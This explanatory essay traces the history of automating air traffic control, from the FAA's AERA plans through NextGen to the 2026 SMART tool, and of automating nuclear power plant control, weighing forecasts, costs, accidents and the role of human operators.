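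The FAA included AERA in its National Airspace System Plan, a long-term modernisation programme released in January 1982, and Congress asked for an independent opinion. OTA's *Review of the FAA 1982 National Airspace System Plan* (1982) called the plan a bold step and its proposals technologically feasible. But some of the experts OTA consulted doubted that people could play an effective part in such an automated system, or step in when it failed. OTA also thought the schedule might be too ambitious.

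OTA had doubts about the savings too. The plan assumed that automation would save a lot of money but included no analysis to support this. The FAA had at least shown its arithmetic for AERA in 1981. Running the centres cost $375 million a year, and the FAA expected traffic to grow by about 60%, which would raise the cost to $600 million if nothing else changed. AERA would at least double the traffic that each controller could handle and so save half of this, or $300 million a year. More direct routes and better altitudes would save airlines about 3% of their fuel, worth another $250 million. To convert these annual savings into a single present value, the FAA assumed that they would start immediately, continue for ever and lose 10% of their value for each year of waiting:

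present value = annual saving × (1 + 0.10) ÷ 0.10 = annual saving × 11

This came to about $6 billion, assuming the savings began immediately. If the same savings had begun in 2000, they would have been worth only about $1 billion in 1981. The FAA argued that a realistic schedule would hardly change the ratio of benefits to costs, but that is true only if the costs also come later, and development costs come before any benefits.

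The traffic forecast was also weak, since OTA found that the FAA's earlier forecasts had tended to be too high. OTA also expected a shortage of airport capacity to be the main limit on aviation's growth. It saw little advantage in moving aircraft faster between airports if they would then be delayed on arrival.

Even on the FAA's figures, the centres would still have needed most of their controllers under AERA. If each controller handled twice as much traffic and there was 1.6 times as much of it, the centres would need about 80% as many controllers as before. The FAA also wanted enough controllers on duty at all times to talk to pilots during severe weather or when an airport suddenly had to accept fewer aircraft, so staffing would depend on the worst hours, when the computer helped least.

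### AERA 1, 2 and 3

The FAA intended to introduce all this in stages. *Operational and Functional Description of the AERA Packages* (Lipps and Swedish, 1983) set out six packages, each giving the computer more to do than the last.

| Package | What the computer would do | What the controller would do |
|---|---|---|
| AERA 1 (two packages) | Predict conflicts and test proposed routes | Work out the solution and issue the clearance |
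| AERA 2.01 | Suggest a general type of manoeuvre | Fill in the details |
| AERA 2.02 | Offer several complete solutions | Choose one and approve sending it |
| AERA 2.03 | Offer one solution and, once it is approved, send the clearance after a set time | Approve the solution, then veto, delay or speed up the clearance if necessary |
| AERA 3 | Resolve routine problems and send the clearances | Handle unusual cases and step in when necessary |

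AERA 1 automated the analysis of traffic and left the decisions to people. All three AERA 2 packages were decision support. Even in AERA 2.03, the controller had to approve the solution (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), but the clearance would then go out unless the controller stopped it in time. Only AERA 3 moved to closed-loop control, dropping the need for approval in most cases, and even then the controller would keep ultimate responsibility.

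Lipps and Swedish wrote that full automation "may never be completely achieved". They wanted every package to work as a complete system, so that the FAA could stop at any point. They expected AERA 1 to provide most of the benefits for airlines and other users, and AERA 2 to make controllers more productive. Full automation would bring the greatest benefits, but the FAA would already have had much of what it wanted by then, which would have made this last and hardest step difficult to justify.

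The FAA set dates for AERA in the 1985 edition of its national plan, which is quoted in *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (Nelson, 2024), a memoir by an engineer who worked on the programme at MITRE. The first computers of the Advanced Automation System, the new equipment on which AERA would run, were to arrive in late 1992. AERA 1 would be in operation in 1993, and AERA 2 and 3 would follow by 2000. The FAA also planned to merge the centres and about 180 airport-area control facilities into about 23 larger ones by 2000.

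The FAA replaced the old mainframes in the centres by 1989, but the new machines performed the same functions. Two teams, led by IBM and Hughes, competed to design the Advanced Automation System, and IBM's team won the contract. In 1994, by Nelson's account, Congress cancelled the system, and AERA lost the computers it needed.

When Nelson left the FAA in 2011, Nelson knew of only one AERA function in service. It was a version of the flight plan probe, part of the first of the six packages, which compares the planned paths of aircraft and warns of conflicts. Nelson may not have known of every function in service, but had spent much of a career on these systems. In 2011 the FAA was still modernising the computers in the en route centres, nearly two decades behind the original schedule, and had started a new programme called NextGen.

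The 1985 forecast was wrong about both what would be automated and when. AERA 1 had not arrived in 1993, and by 2000 no computer was resolving conflicts and sending out clearances by itself. The FAA never had the system that was expected to double each controller's capacity, so that prediction was never tested. Controllers remained responsible for keeping aircraft apart, although the 1981 concept would have given the routine part of that responsibility to the computer.

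### Who would have benefited

The FAA promised in the 1985 plan that modernisation would reduce its costs to the taxpayer. Nelson was on the MITRE team that checked whether the Advanced Automation System would deliver that saving. The team completed one analysis in 1985 and a second between 1987 and 1989, and found no net saving for the FAA.

Maintenance would cost more because the new workstations would have larger displays and their own processors. A controller's existing workstation had little that could go wrong, with one main screen, a small auxiliary display and a printer for the paper strips that showed flight details. Nelson found no data to confirm that the old computers were wearing out, a fear that had led some people to expect savings.

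Merging the control rooms might reduce the number of staff, but controllers in the large new facilities would earn more, because the FAA paid them according to how much traffic their facility handled. The changes in staffing and maintenance costs would at best cancel out, leaving nothing to offset the large cost of buying the system. In 1981, savings on controllers had made up more than half of AERA's expected benefit.

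Airlines and other airspace users stood to gain a great deal because AERA would let aircraft fly closer to their most efficient routes, and even small savings per flight would add up as traffic grew. The team found that these benefits comfortably exceeded the entire cost of the system. But the FAA would have to pay for the system from its own budget, while the savings would go to the users.

The team also expected the system to cost more than the FAA said. It used the agency's budget estimates in its first analysis, but for the second it analyzed the risks itself and in 1987 arrived at a substantially higher figure. Nelson remembers that the official estimate had risen almost exactly to that level by 1994, and recalls an Aviation Week article mentioning costs of around $3 billion. Nelson no longer has the detailed results, so this part of the account depends on a memory from thirty years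 earlier.

### Why the programme ended

Many of Nelson's colleagues thought the FAA had tried to change too much at once in a "big bang", and that a complex system should develop gradually. Nelson disagrees, arguing that the FAA was coordinating several separate projects, as anyone modernising such a system must. The AERA packages support Nelson's view, since the engineers had designed them to arrive one at a time and to be useful individually. But they all depended on the same new computers, so the plan to introduce the software gradually failed when the hardware was lost.

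Nelson blames the programme's managers for not planning for the rising costs and delays that usually occur in large projects. Nelson also blames Congress, which was trying to restrain spending, for expecting automation to reduce the FAA's budget when its main purpose was to improve the service to air traffic. Nelson is hardly a neutral witness, having worked on both the cost analysis and AERA 3 and been among those outraged by the cancellation. Nelson also admits that the people involved never agreed on what went wrong. Still, the explanation fits what the team found about costs and benefits.

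Domogala, writing on behalf of the controllers' federation, draws a different lesson from the same memoir. Domogala argues that the planners overestimated the savings from employing fewer controllers and forgot about contingencies, since some large airport-area facilities would have had to stay open, with staff, as backups. The point about savings is sound, because higher pay in the merged facilities would have reduced them. The point about contingencies is weaker, because keeping the backup facilities was an option Nelson favoured rather than a requirement the planners had overlooked, and the FAA had already devoted a long chapter to failures in 1981.

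Opposition from controllers doesn't seem to have stopped the project either. The FAA and MITRE set up teams of controllers to discuss each stage of AERA, and part of Nelson's job was to persuade them that they would be better off supervising the automation than directing every aircraft. Nelson thinks this had some success, although the controllers knew that their jobs were at stake.

AERA 3 also had technical problems that more money might not have solved by 2000. Air traffic control has a second layer, traffic flow management, which limits how many aircraft head for a busy airport or region at once. People still did much of this work by hand. Nelson realised that without a controller at the sector, the exchanges between the two layers would also have to be automatic, and the programmers were not working on that.

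Nelson's idea for doing this built on the work of a colleague, Niedringhaus, who had used linear programming, a method for finding the best solution within a set of limits, to plan routes that kept aircraft apart. The same mathematics can calculate the effect of each limit, such as the extra distance it makes aircraft fly. Nelson wanted to use these figures like prices, to steer aircraft away from crowded airspace without dictating every route. MITRE had about 150 people working on AERA around 1990, but Nelson could not build a convincing simulation alone, and the idea went no further.

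## Air traffic control from the 2025 vision to the AI tools of 2026

Four years after AERA lost the computers it needed, a panel of the National Research Council advised the FAA on how much to automate in its next attempt. The panel wanted computers to gather, combine and display information, and programs to help controllers resolve conflicts and space aircraft for landing. A computer could make decisions that involved little uncertainty or risk. For riskier decisions, it should do no more than suggest one option, which is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The controller would then give the instruction by hand or voice, because having to do so encourages a person to review it. By this standard, AERA 3 and the automatic sending of approved clearances in AERA 2.03 both went too far.

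The panel's main reason was what happens when the automation fails. It tied the safety of such a failure to one margin:

margin = time available − time the controller needs to recover

Automation can shrink this margin in two ways. It lets more aircraft into the same airspace, which leaves less time before two of them come too close. It also takes away the controller's practice and knowledge of the traffic, so recovery takes longer. In an invented example, a controller today has 180 seconds to prevent a loss of separation and needs 60, which leaves a margin of 120 seconds. If denser traffic cuts the available time to 90 seconds and an out-of-practice controller needs 75, the margin falls to 15 seconds.

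The panel left open the possibility of higher levels of automation under certain conditions, including designs that would keep controllers alert, aware of the traffic and in practice. It also asked for experiments to measure how quickly people respond to unexpected emergencies, so its limit on automation rested more on judgement than on measured response times. It was even more wary of "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and, in some versions, keep a safe distance from other aircraft themselves. The panel thought computer systems that learn were not yet ready for operational use.

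### Automated Airspace

Erzberger, a NASA engineer, thought the controller was the main limit on capacity. One person can follow only so many aircraft, and dividing the airspace into smaller sectors helps less each time, because every new boundary adds a handover. Erzberger therefore proposed the Automated Airspace concept, in which software would take over from controllers in keeping aircraft apart. Erzberger presented the concept in 2001 and developed it with a colleague, Paielli, in 2002.

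The system would work in three layers. A computer on the ground would plan conflict-free paths and send them by data link to the cockpit, where the aircraft's own flight computer could follow them. A second, independent program on the ground would check only the next few minutes and send a simple manoeuvre if it found a conflict the first had missed. The third layer was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners already carried. Controllers would handle emergencies, unusual requests and aircraft without the equipment.

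The concept resembled AERA 3, which also had a separate program to catch conflicts the planning missed. The 1998 panel was counting on a controller to step in when the main computer failed, while Erzberger was counting on a second program simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. The case for a second program is strong if the two programs fail independently. If the first missed one conflict in 10,000 and the second one in 1,000 (again invented figures), both would miss only one in 10 million. But if both took an aircraft's altitude from the same faulty source, they could miss the same conflict, much as the level controller at Texas City would have relied on the same bad transmitter as the operator.

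Layers can also contradict each other. The panel had warned about this in 1998, when it considered systems for closely spaced runways. It wanted engineers to analyse every way any redundant systems in the air and on the ground might give conflicting guidance.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling them and other traffic from two workstations while a colleague rested. Technicians were working on the radar and telephone systems, so the controller did not have the usual visual warning of a conflict.

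TCAS works without ground equipment. Each aircraft's unit sends a radio signal to the other's transponder, which replies with its altitude. The unit then estimates the time left, roughly by dividing distance by closing speed. Two jets 10 miles apart and closing at 960 knots have about 37 seconds. The two units coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

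The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend only 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

Either instruction might have prevented the collision by itself. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have been 1,110 feet below it at the moment they collided. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, because the system did not send its advisories to the ground. German investigators blamed the late detection and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending, but also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete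 and partly contradictory. The Swiss air traffic company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested.

The machine's advice was sound, and the controller's instruction was late but workable, so this was not simply a failure of automation or of a person. There was no rule, known to everyone, about whether the machine or the controller had authority. In 1998 the National Research Council had recommended training pilots better so that they would respond to TCAS consistently, letting controllers see its instructions, and making sure that everyone involved always knew who or what was in charge.

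The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, afterwards made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. While they do so, the controller is not responsible for keeping their aircraft apart from others. The machine's instruction therefore takes precedence over the controller's for less than a minute in a narrowly defined emergency, although a pilot usually still carries it out.

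### The vision for 2025

In 2003 the United States began planning the Next Generation Air Transportation System, or NextGen, which was meant to handle up to three times as much traffic by 2025. The 2007 concept of operations relied on automation to reach that capacity. Computers would manage many flight paths and much of the separation between aircraft, crews would keep their own distance from other aircraft in some airspace, and controllers would spend more of their time managing traffic flows. The plan also called for satellite tracking in place of radar and digital messages in place of much of the radio talk, according to Flying's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push*.

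The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, has written 50 reports on NextGen and related programmes. The last of these, *Observations and Lessons Learned From OIG Reviews*, came out in 2025, the year NextGen was supposed to be complete. By December 2024 the FAA had spent more than $15 billion and achieved only about 16% of the total expected benefits. Many key programmes were over budget and would not be finished until 2030 or later. The auditors did credit NextGen with some shorter delays and lower operating costs for airlines.

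The FAA replied that the programme would still pay for itself. According to AIN (2025), an aviation news service, the agency expects between $36 billion and $63 billion in benefits by 2040, "in return for the $15 billion spent so far". That would be $2.40 to $4.20 for each dollar, but most of the benefits are still to come, and the $15 billion leaves out the cost of finishing the work and what airlines pay to equip their aircraft. The auditors estimated the total cost, including the airlines' share, at $36 billion, which the low end of the FAA's range would only just cover.

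Even if the FAA is right about the money, the forecast for 2025 failed because computers had not taken over routine separation by then and controllers were still responsible for it. Traffic had not tripled either, so nobody can say whether the planned system would have coped. OTA had criticized the FAA's traffic forecasts on similar grounds in 1982. The planners set a target for capacity but gave no number of controllers, so there is no staffing forecast to score.

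The FAA's progress reports could make NextGen look closer to schedule than it was. The agency told Congress that all major NextGen systems would be in place by 2025, but AIN's *DOT Inspector General Report Faults FAA NextGen Progress* (2024) explains that "in place" meant each system would be working in at least one location.

### Delays that had nothing to do with automated decisions

Much of what arrived late was equipment that does not make decisions. One example is digital messaging between controllers and pilots, which GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed. The FAA brought better digital communication services to airport towers early. But it did not meet its goal of having initial services at all 20 facilities for en route flights by September 2021, and eight were still waiting in August 2023. The FAA said the pandemic had played a large part in its missed milestones, for instance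 by delaying tests and training.

Moving flight details from paper strips to screens was slow too. When Washington's Reagan airport switched in February 2026, it was one of only 15 American airports to have done so, according to the FAA's *Duffy Debuts DCA’s Upgrade from Paper to Electronic Flight Strips* (2026).

Other benefits depended on airlines buying new equipment for their aircraft. The DOT Office of Inspector General also blamed the FAA for unrealistic plans and budgets, and for failing to show airlines and others clearly what they would gain. AERA had run into the same trouble when it lost its computers. NextGen is therefore better evidence of how long a public agency takes to replace equipment at hundreds of sites that cannot close during the work. It is poor evidence that computers cannot keep aircraft apart, or that controllers would refuse to let them, because the FAA never got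 far enough to find out.

The successor programme, a $31.5 billion plan called the Brand New Air Traffic Control System, begins with that equipment. The Department of Transportation wants to install 27,000 radios, 612 radars and 450 digital voice switches by the end of 2028.

### Europe's later dates

The European Union started a similar programme, SESAR, in the mid-2000s. It originally aimed to triple capacity and halve the cost of air traffic management per flight by 2020. The 2020 edition of the European master plan set 2040 as the target date for a "Digital European Sky", and the edition adopted in late 2024 moved the date to 2045. The plan grades automation from 0, where people do nearly everything, to 5, where the system needs no human help. In its vision for 2045, people still supervise highly automated systems.

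Europe's target date moved back 25 years over two decades. That looks worse than NextGen's record, but the later plans are partly different forecasts because they also cover drones and other new kinds of traffic. The earlier dates should be scored against the goals set at the time, including tripling capacity by 2020, which Europe did not achieve.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a roadmap for AI in 2020 and revised it in 2023. The roadmap has three levels: AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with a person, and advanced automation. EASA expected the first approvals of AI assistance around 2025 and autonomous airline flights no earlier than 2035. Those dates largely reflect what the industry expected for aircraft, so they are weak evidence about control rooms. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed guidance on making AI trustworthy, but only for the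 first two levels, so the rules that an unsupervised system would need are still to come.

### SMART

In June 2026 the FAA hired Air Space Intelligence, which already sold planning software to airlines. The Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (2026) describes two connected products. One is a new system for managing traffic flows that replaces decades-old software at the FAA's national command centre in Virginia. The other is an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories). The FAA promised to start using SMART that autumn and did so in September, at the three main airports around Washington.

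SMART combines 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and the number of controllers on duty, according to *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026). The tool predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and recommends routes and departure times, updating them as conditions change, according to the FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*. The "conflicts" it looks for are mostly clashes in the schedule, whereas AERA looked for pairs of aircraft that might come too close.

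In a made-up example, an airport can land 40 aircraft an hour and 38 are due between five and six o'clock. A thunderstorm forecast cuts the limit to 30. Without a plan, eight aircraft would have to circle or wait on the ground at short notice. A tool of this kind could detect the problem in the morning and suggest that some flights leave later and others take a route around the storm.

Officials at the command centre pass the recommendations on to controllers, who can follow or ignore them. According to the FAA's fact sheet, controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. This is decision support, which is within the limit the 1998 panel set for risky decisions. It is used for traffic flow management, a planning task where there is usually time to correct a bad suggestion.

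FedScoop reported that the contract for both products is worth nearly $876 million over 12 years. Airlines were already using Air Space Intelligence's product, which helps explain how the FAA could start within three months. An airline manager says in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that Alaska Airlines' dispatchers, who plan its flights, doubted the software at first, and that it took a while to persuade them it was an aid that would not "run rogue". Sceptics still wonder whether a tool for one airline's dispatchers can work for the whole country's airspace.

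Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has promised much less automation than the FAA did in the 1980s. *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers* (Ryan, 2026) reports that he expects "a slow roll into the airspace", with AI providing information and controllers making the decisions. AERA was supposed to reduce the need for controllers, but in 2026 the country was short of them and the government was trying to recruit more.

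Members of Congress objected to the tool despite its modest role, amid what Rose (2026), in *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, describes as rising public anxiety about AI. In a letter of 9 October, they wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had heard from several sources that some safety workers learned of the tool only days before it arrived, or not at all. They also asked why the FAA had chosen Washington, where a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter killed 67 people in January 2025. More than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause the tool (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). Democrats on the House transportation committee asked GAO to review how the agency had assessed the risks (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*).

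The letter treats SMART as part of a safety-critical system, while the FAA describes it as a planning layer. Both are fair. The tool cannot turn an aircraft, but a bad forecast could send more traffic into a sector than its controllers can comfortably handle. The requests for test results and training are therefore reasonable, even though a person approves every change. The FAA went ahead with a national rollout, and *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 24 November that House Democrats were again asking for details of the safety testing, training and oversight.

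## Automation of large nuclear power plants

Decades ago, nuclear engineers automated the most urgent decision in a plant, which is when to shut down the reactor. A reactor makes heat by a chain reaction. If its power rises too high or its cooling water flows too slowly, the fuel may overheat before the operators have worked out what is wrong, so equipment stops the reaction automatically.

### Shutdown and power control

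*Control and safety computers in CANDU power stations* (Gilbert, 1985) describes how the CANDU, a Canadian reactor design, shuts down automatically. Gilbert managed the electronics branch at Atomic Energy of Canada, which developed the CANDU. When sensors detect a sign of danger, such as high power or low coolant flow, the shutdown system releases rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. The rods drop into the reactor under their own weight.

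Three separate channels of instruments watch the reactor, and the rods drop when at least two of the three call for it. If each channel misses a danger with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that the whole system misses it is:

3q² × (1 − q) + q³

Each CANDU shutdown system has three channels and stops the reactor when at least two of them call for it, so one broken sensor cannot stop the plant by itself. If each channel independently failed 1 time in 100, an invented figure, the system would fail about 3 times in 10,000. The designers' target was at most one failure in 1,000 attempts. Since the mid-1970s, CANDU reactors have had two such systems, either of which can shut down the reactor alone. At the target rate, both should fail together at most once in a million attempts if their failures are independent. To make it less likely that the channels all miss the same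 accident, each must be able to detect every accident considered in the design by two different measurements.

Canadian engineers also gave computers the routine work of running the plant. The prototype station, Douglas Point, had a single computer that scanned alarms, monitored temperatures and regulated power. The commercial stations that followed, beginning with Pickering A in 1971, had two. Both computers receive all the sensor readings and run identical programs, but only the master's outputs are connected to the plant. If a self-check finds a fault, control switches to the standby.

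The CANDU designers used direct digital control, but to avoid the backup systems that had made it so costly in other industries, they used a second computer as the reserve. Gilbert reported that the pair of computers had been available 99.8% of the time over more than 50 system-years. That still allows about 17 hours of downtime a year, four times what the first prospective users of direct digital control were willing to accept.

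*Computer Control in CANDU Plants* (Popovic, Patterson and colleagues) reports that computers control all the major functions of these plants, including reactor power, boiler pressure and water level, and refuelling, which a CANDU can do while running. The computers took in 1,152 analog readings at Pickering A and 2,080 at Darlington, a later station. The Canadian nuclear regulator explains that the control computers are meant to keep the plant within its limits so that the shutdown systems need not act (CNSC, 2019). The shutdown systems are separate, so a failure of the control computers should not disable them.

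Engineers brought computers into the shutdown systems later and more cautiously. From July 1982, small computers made some of the shutdown decisions in one CANDU model. Their programs ran in a single simple loop and checked themselves on every other pass by processing stored test data instead of real readings. If a computer stopped working, a timer made its channel vote for shutdown. The designers planned 15 computers for Darlington to handle all the shutdown functions of one reactor, along with their testing and displays.

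Computer control has lasted in these plants. L3Harris' *CANDU Plant Computer Systems* (2024), a vendor's data sheet, lists customers in six countries and offers support until 2035. But computer control did not remove the operators from the control rooms. Gilbert's account of Darlington includes an operator's desk in the middle of the main control room, and Gilbert expected the room to improve through better displays.

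### Three Mile Island

Other countries' nuclear industries were slower to adopt digital control, and in the United States an accident changed what the regulator wanted from a control room. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The steam generators could no longer carry away enough heat, so pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system until a relief valve opened. Within seconds, the reactor shut down automatically.

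The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

The operators also misjudged how much water was in the reactor. They had no gauge for its level, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that keeps the system under pressure. Because water was leaving through the valve at the top of that tank, the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators concluded that the system was too full and cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically, and about half the core melted.

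The automatic equipment responded correctly in the first minutes, but operators then overrode it because of misleading instrument readings. The NRC put most of its effort into better information and more staff rather than into preventing such overrides.

The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* records the changes to control rooms. Every US commercial plant, running or under construction, had to undergo a detailed review of its control room design. Plants with pressurised water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island, had to install a way of detecting the water level in the reactor. Each plant also needed a safety parameter display, which shows the most important readings on one console. The NRC said this display should not wait for other improvements. Even so, when its staff checked 57 units, a large percentage of the display designs fell short, and in 1989 the agency was still sending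 utilities advice on how to get the displays right.

The NRC also considered a computer that would diagnose a disturbance early and suggest what to do about it. Its staff assumed that this would reduce operator errors by 2% and prevent some unplanned shutdowns. For a pressurised water reactor, they estimated the avoided downtime as:

4.63 disturbances a year × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.75 days = 0.69 days a year

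Here 0.80 is the share of disturbances an operator could respond to, 0.25 is the share of those responses that would prevent a shutdown, and 0.75 days is the average shutdown length. With replacement power at $300,000 a day, 134 plants would save about $870 million over 30 years, at a cost of about $360 million. On these figures, utilities had a financial reason to buy such a computer whether or not it made the plant safer. But the staff admitted that the benefits and costs were extremely hard to quantify, and the 2% was an assumption rather than a measurement.

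### The minimum staffing rule

Before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior operator (someone licensed to direct the other operators) had to be at the plant for start-ups, refuelling and recovery from unplanned shutdowns, but could otherwise be on call. In July 1980 the NRC told utilities to keep a senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor was not in cold shutdown. Plants then needed at least two senior operators on site, so that one of them, the shift supervisor, could still walk around the plant.

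In *Proposed Rulemaking Concerning Staffing at Nuclear Power Plants*, Dircks (1982) asked the NRC's commissioners to turn this policy into a regulation. Several investigations of the accident had called for stronger shifts, and a large majority of utilities already met the proposed numbers. The NRC published the final rule on 11 July 1983, as section 50.54(m) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

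The rule sets a minimum number of licensed people for each shift. The table gives these minimums, as listed in NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (2005), for when every unit at the site is running. A unit is one reactor with its generating equipment.

| Units running | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators | Total per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
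| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

A single unit that is shut down needs only one operator and one senior operator. While a unit runs, one operator must always be at its controls and a senior operator must be in the control room. The NRC says its policy is to require enough people to run the plant safely, "plus one more", in case something happens to one of them. It also expects a plant to have enough licensed staff for five rotating shifts, so a single-unit plant with four people on duty in the control room needs at least 20.

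The minimum number of licensed operators depends on how many units and control rooms a site has, regardless of how much is automated. Running two units from one control room instead of two could reduce the shift from seven people to five. Automating every task in the room would not reduce the required crew unless the utility obtained an exemption or built a new reactor under later rules that let applicants propose and justify their own staffing. This weakened the business case for automation, since at most plants the computer could not pay for itself by cutting the number of licensed operators below the minimum.

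### Forecasts of computer-run plants

Robert Uhrig made the best-known forecast in the November 1989 issue of Nuclear Technology, a journal of the American Nuclear Society, when the rule was six years old. He argued that demands for safety, better performance, protection of investments and lower environmental impact "will inevitably lead to automation of most nuclear power plant functions." He thought automation could dramatically reduce minor glitches at plants that otherwise performed well, and could reassure the public. To achieve this, he wanted support for research on fault-tolerant control systems, checks on sensor readings, robots, neural networks and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The article's abstract does not include a year for any of these developments or a forecast of the number of operators.

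IAEA staff had been more cautious. In *Nuclear power and the electronics revolution*, Konstantinov, Joosten and Neboyan (1985) expected computers to diagnose the state of the plant, recommend corrective actions and even carry them out. But they described these systems as support for the operator, and wrote that it would take more experience to know what the future control room would look like. They gave dates only for robots that inspect and repair equipment. They expected robots guided by an operator to be in wide use by 2000, and wrote that most experts expected practical autonomous ones a decade or two later.

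Miki, Endou and Himeno of Japan's Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation pursued the more radical goal of replacing the operator. Their 1991 paper, *Development of Operator Thinking Model and Its Application to Nuclear Reactor Plant*, presented a model of how an operator thinks and reported that their method was very effective for building expert systems that "replace the reactor operator's role" with AI. The manufacturer Toshiba instead designed a system to help an operator who supervised the plant. The system, described in *An intelligent man-machine system for future nuclear power plants*, combined an automatic controller for sequences of steps with an adviser program and a new kind of display.

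The US Department of Energy paid for research at two national laboratories, General Electric and several universities. *Research and development on the application of advanced control technologies* names PRISM, a reactor design cooled by liquid metal, as the intended plant. The design's natural physical responses would counter many disturbances without control action, which made it a good place to try new control methods. The same paper describes the cheap, fast computers in other new designs as the first step of an evolution. Both countries therefore had public research on automating the operator's work, but this is weak evidence that either government had committed to a plant without operators.

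Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were still looking forward to "the fully automated plant" in 2002. March-Leuba, Mullens and Wood (2002), in *NERI Project 99-119. Task 1. Advanced Control Tools and Methods*, predicted that plants of the 21st century would use more automation, and built a program that designs controllers by itself. An engineer enters the requirements, and the program tries different controllers and settings on a simulated plant. Of those that meet the requirements, it picks the one with the least "control effort":

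control effort = ∫ (du/dt)² dt

Here u is the controller's output, so the formula penalises fast movements, which wear out equipment. In one test the program had to raise the simulated water level in a steam generator by 10% without overshooting by more than 2%. The control effort was 0.11 when the program had five seconds to do this and 0.40 when it had only two.

The researchers then simulated faults that limited the flow of water. When the maximum flow fell to 125% of normal, the program found new settings that still met a three-second requirement. At 115%, no settings could meet it because the fastest possible response took about four seconds. The program would then notify the operator. Although the project aimed at full automation, a person would have to weigh safety and output and decide whether to relax the requirement or repair the plant.

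By then digital control had spread more slowly in nuclear plants than elsewhere. Konstantinov and colleagues had blamed standardisation, the long wait between designing a plant and building it, and worries about the safety and reliability of new systems. IAEA's *Advanced control systems to improve nuclear power plant reliability and efficiency* (1997) found that ordinary power stations and factories had widely adopted digital systems, while "safety and licensing considerations" had slowed their adoption in nuclear plants. Utilities were replacing analog equipment anyway, partly because it was ageing and they could no longer get spare parts, so a plant might have installed a digital controller only because the old one was out of production.

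Two decades later, the replacement was still going on. Hallbert and Thomas (2017) describe a Department of Energy programme of 20 pilot projects for existing plants, spread over 16 years.

### Lipták's case against manual safety

Béla Lipták, a consultant who edited a standard handbook on instruments and automation, thought this caution was itself dangerous. *Why Nuclear Needs Process Automation* (Lipták, 2012) starts from a difference between nuclear and fossil-fuel plants. An operator can shut off the fuel to a boiler, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so the plant must cool it even if every power supply fails. If cooling fails, the metal around the fuel can react with water and produce hydrogen, which may explode.

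Lipták concluded that these responses were too urgent to leave to people. He compared automatic safety systems to air bags in cars, which nobody expects the driver to set off. According to *ISA book says automation can prevent nuclear power plant disasters* (2013), the publisher's announcement of his book, he believed that automation would have prevented the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. He wanted regulators to license a plant, or extend its licence, only if it met four conditions:

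- It shuts down automatically even with no electric power, whatever its operators or managers do.
- Its emergency cooling runs on something that is always available, such as gravity or steam from the fuel's remaining heat.
- Nitrogen fills the inner containment, and the plant vents gas through filters automatically when hydrogen or steam pressure becomes dangerous.
- Nobody can switch off the automatic shutdown, including a hacker.

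Three Mile Island supports part of this, since the core would probably have survived if the operators had been unable to cut back the emergency pumps. But Lipták's account of the accident is unreliable. He writes that the plant could not automatically shut down the reactor or start backup cooling when the flow of water stopped, and leaves out that the reactor shut down automatically and that emergency pumps started.

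Fukushima is a weaker example for automation, though a strong one for his second condition. The reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck in March 2011. The tsunami then knocked out most of the power for the cooling systems and instruments, and a faster computer could not have pumped water without it. Cooling by gravity would have helped, but that requires changing the plant's pipes and tanks, and it would help just as much with operators in charge.

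The IAEA made the main argument against Lipták's position in 1992, two decades before his book. It argued that even a plant with automatic emergency action needs operators to handle whatever its designers did not foresee. A system that nobody can switch off is only as good as its sensors and its designers' list of possible accidents. If several hydrogen detectors failed in the same way, Lipták's third condition would make the plant vent its containment needlessly, and his fourth suggests that operators should not be trusted to stop such systems. Voting between channels reduces the risk of false venting but does not protect against a fault that all the channels share.

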